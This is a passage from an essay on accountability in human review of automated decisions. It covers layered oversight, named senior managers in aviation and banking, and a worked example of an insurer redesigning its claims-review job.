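If the nurse answers for less, someone else needs to answer for the rest. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. One person corrects individual outputs in real time, others watch how the system performs over weeks and can redesign or retrain it, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. This would relieve reviewers of having to notice when the system gets worse, which they do badly. Most physicians in the heart-sound trial failed to notice the AI's decline, but an analyst with the results of thousands of cases might have seen it quickly.

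Aviation also offers a model for the person in charge. EU rules require an airline to appoint an "accountable manager" with the authority to ensure that the airline can pay for its operations and carry them out to the required standard. This ties accountability to control of the budget, which a reviewer almost never has.

Britain introduced a similar principle in banking in 2016, when regulators began holding named senior managers responsible for particular parts of a bank. In 2018, many TSB customers lost access to their accounts after the bank moved its data to a new computer system. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to manage the risks from an outside supplier. He had been responsible for the project, unlike the branch staff who had to face the customers.

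In the regulator's 2020 evaluation, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because firms have an incentive to tell their regulator so.

Making a manager accountable can also move the crumple zone up one level. A hospital might appoint a "head of AI safety" who writes policies but cannot change the quota or suspend the chatbot. Much like the nurse, she would answer for harm she had little power to prevent.

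### Redesigning a claims-review job

A hypothetical insurer shows how the measures fit together. Its software recommends whether to pay or refuse claims for home damage. Each reviewer spends seven hours a day on 120 claims, or three and a half minutes per claim. She sees the recommendation and a short summary, must write a justification whenever she disagrees, and is warned if a decision later proves wrong.

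The insurer first lets the software pay small, straightforward claims by itself. That removes 80 of each reviewer's 120 daily claims and leaves ten and a half minutes for each of the other 40, which include every proposed refusal. If 3 percent of the automatic payments are wrong, and each error costs £100, the insurer loses about £240 a day per reviewer. The insurer automates payments but not refusals because wrongly paying a claim does not harm the customer. It then makes seven other changes.

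| Measure | Information | Authority | Time | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay small, clear claims automatically | – | – | Three times as much per remaining claim | Claims director answers for these payments |
| Open the full file | Photographs, policy and repair estimates | – | Uses some of the extra time | – |
| Hold a claim for two days | Reviewer can ask for documents | Can delay a decision | No penalty for the delay | – |
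| Pause one type of claim | – | Can stop the software until a second person checks | – | No penalty for a reasonable false alarm |
| Use the same short form for every decision | – | Makes overriding easier | Saves writing | Disagreeing no longer attracts special scrutiny |
| Report on appeals and overrides each week | Shows which decisions held up | – | Takes a few minutes | Used for learning, not discipline |
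| Audit a random sample | – | – | – | Reviewer answers for her process |
| Make the claims director accountable | – | Director can change or withdraw the software | Director sets the quota | Moves up from the reviewer |

Some of these measures depend on others. A reviewer with three and a half minutes gains little from being able to open a forty-page file, and the power to pause the software helps only a reviewer who knows enough to recognise a fault. If the file were missing, the insurer could not make up for it by excusing the reviewer's mistakes, because customers would still receive wrong refusals.

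The reviewer would still be accountable in the redesigned job. If the photographs clearly showed storm damage and she had ten minutes to look at them, but she refused the claim because the software recommended refusal, the mistake would be largely her fault. The changes might also make her work harder in one respect, since the software would handle the easy cases and leave her with 40 difficult ones.

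### Wrongful stops and carelessness

Reviewers with the power to pause a system will sometimes pause one that is working. Suppose the insurer's software has a serious fault on one day in a hundred. The reviewers pause it on 80 percent of the bad days and 5 percent of the others. Over a thousand days, they pause it 8 times when it has a serious fault and about 50 times when it doesn't, so roughly six out of seven pauses are false alarms. An employer who punished false alarms would punish most uses of the power, and reviewers would soon stop using it.

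It is better to keep the disruption from each pause small. A trade column, Process Excellence Network's *A Sense of Control*, describes a car plant in New Jersey where every worker on the line had a button that could shut down the factory. Together, the workers used the buttons 20 to 30 times a day for about ten seconds each time, and the plant lost less than five minutes a day. This is an anecdote, and a ten-second pause on an assembly line is much less disruptive than an hour without drug recommendations on a ward. The insurer could limit the disruption by letting reviewers pause only one type of claim and having a second person decide within the hour.

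The same column describes a laboratory experiment in which people benefited greatly from having a button that none of them pressed. Merely believing that one has control can apparently help. Giving reviewers a button they dare not use might therefore make them feel better without protecting anyone from the system's errors.

Making people answer for less has a different drawback, which is that they may check less carefully. Students in Skitka's experiments checked an automated aid more carefully when they had to answer for their accuracy, and Cigna's doctors had little reason to read files when few patients would appeal. An employer who promised never to blame reviewers might also leave them with little reason to check. This is why process checks and just culture both keep some accountability. Martin and Wall's experiment suggests that reducing responsibility may help most where an employer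 cannot reduce the workload, but that employer also has the greatest need for people to keep checking.

### When the reviewer does not improve decisions

Some reviewers would make little difference even if they had the file, the time and the authority. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to help when the people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so people are probably now the weaker partner in more tasks.

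Parker and Grote describe an experiment by Itoh and Inagaki in which a design that gave humans no chance to intervene was safer than two designs that gave them the final say. They also report the argument that very complex systems should run without human control, and that designers and the organisations that use the systems should answer for the results. In the drone experiment, taking away people's choice also improved their results but made them feel less responsible.

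An employer can test whether a reviewer improves decisions by comparing the system's errors with and without her. Suppose the software gets 30 out of 1,000 claims wrong. A reviewer corrects 12 of these but also overturns 25 correct decisions, which leaves 43 errors. Unless the 12 errors she corrects are much more serious than the 25 she introduces, customers would be better off without her review. The employer should run this test only after giving her the file and enough time, because without them a bad result may be due to the job rather than the reviewer.

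If she still makes the decisions worse, the insurer should remove her from the approval process instead of asking her to try harder. The 30 errors would remain, and the claims director would answer for them. European and British law would generally still entitle customers to have a person reconsider a significant automated decision. She might do more good handling those requests, because customers' complaints often include information that the software never had.
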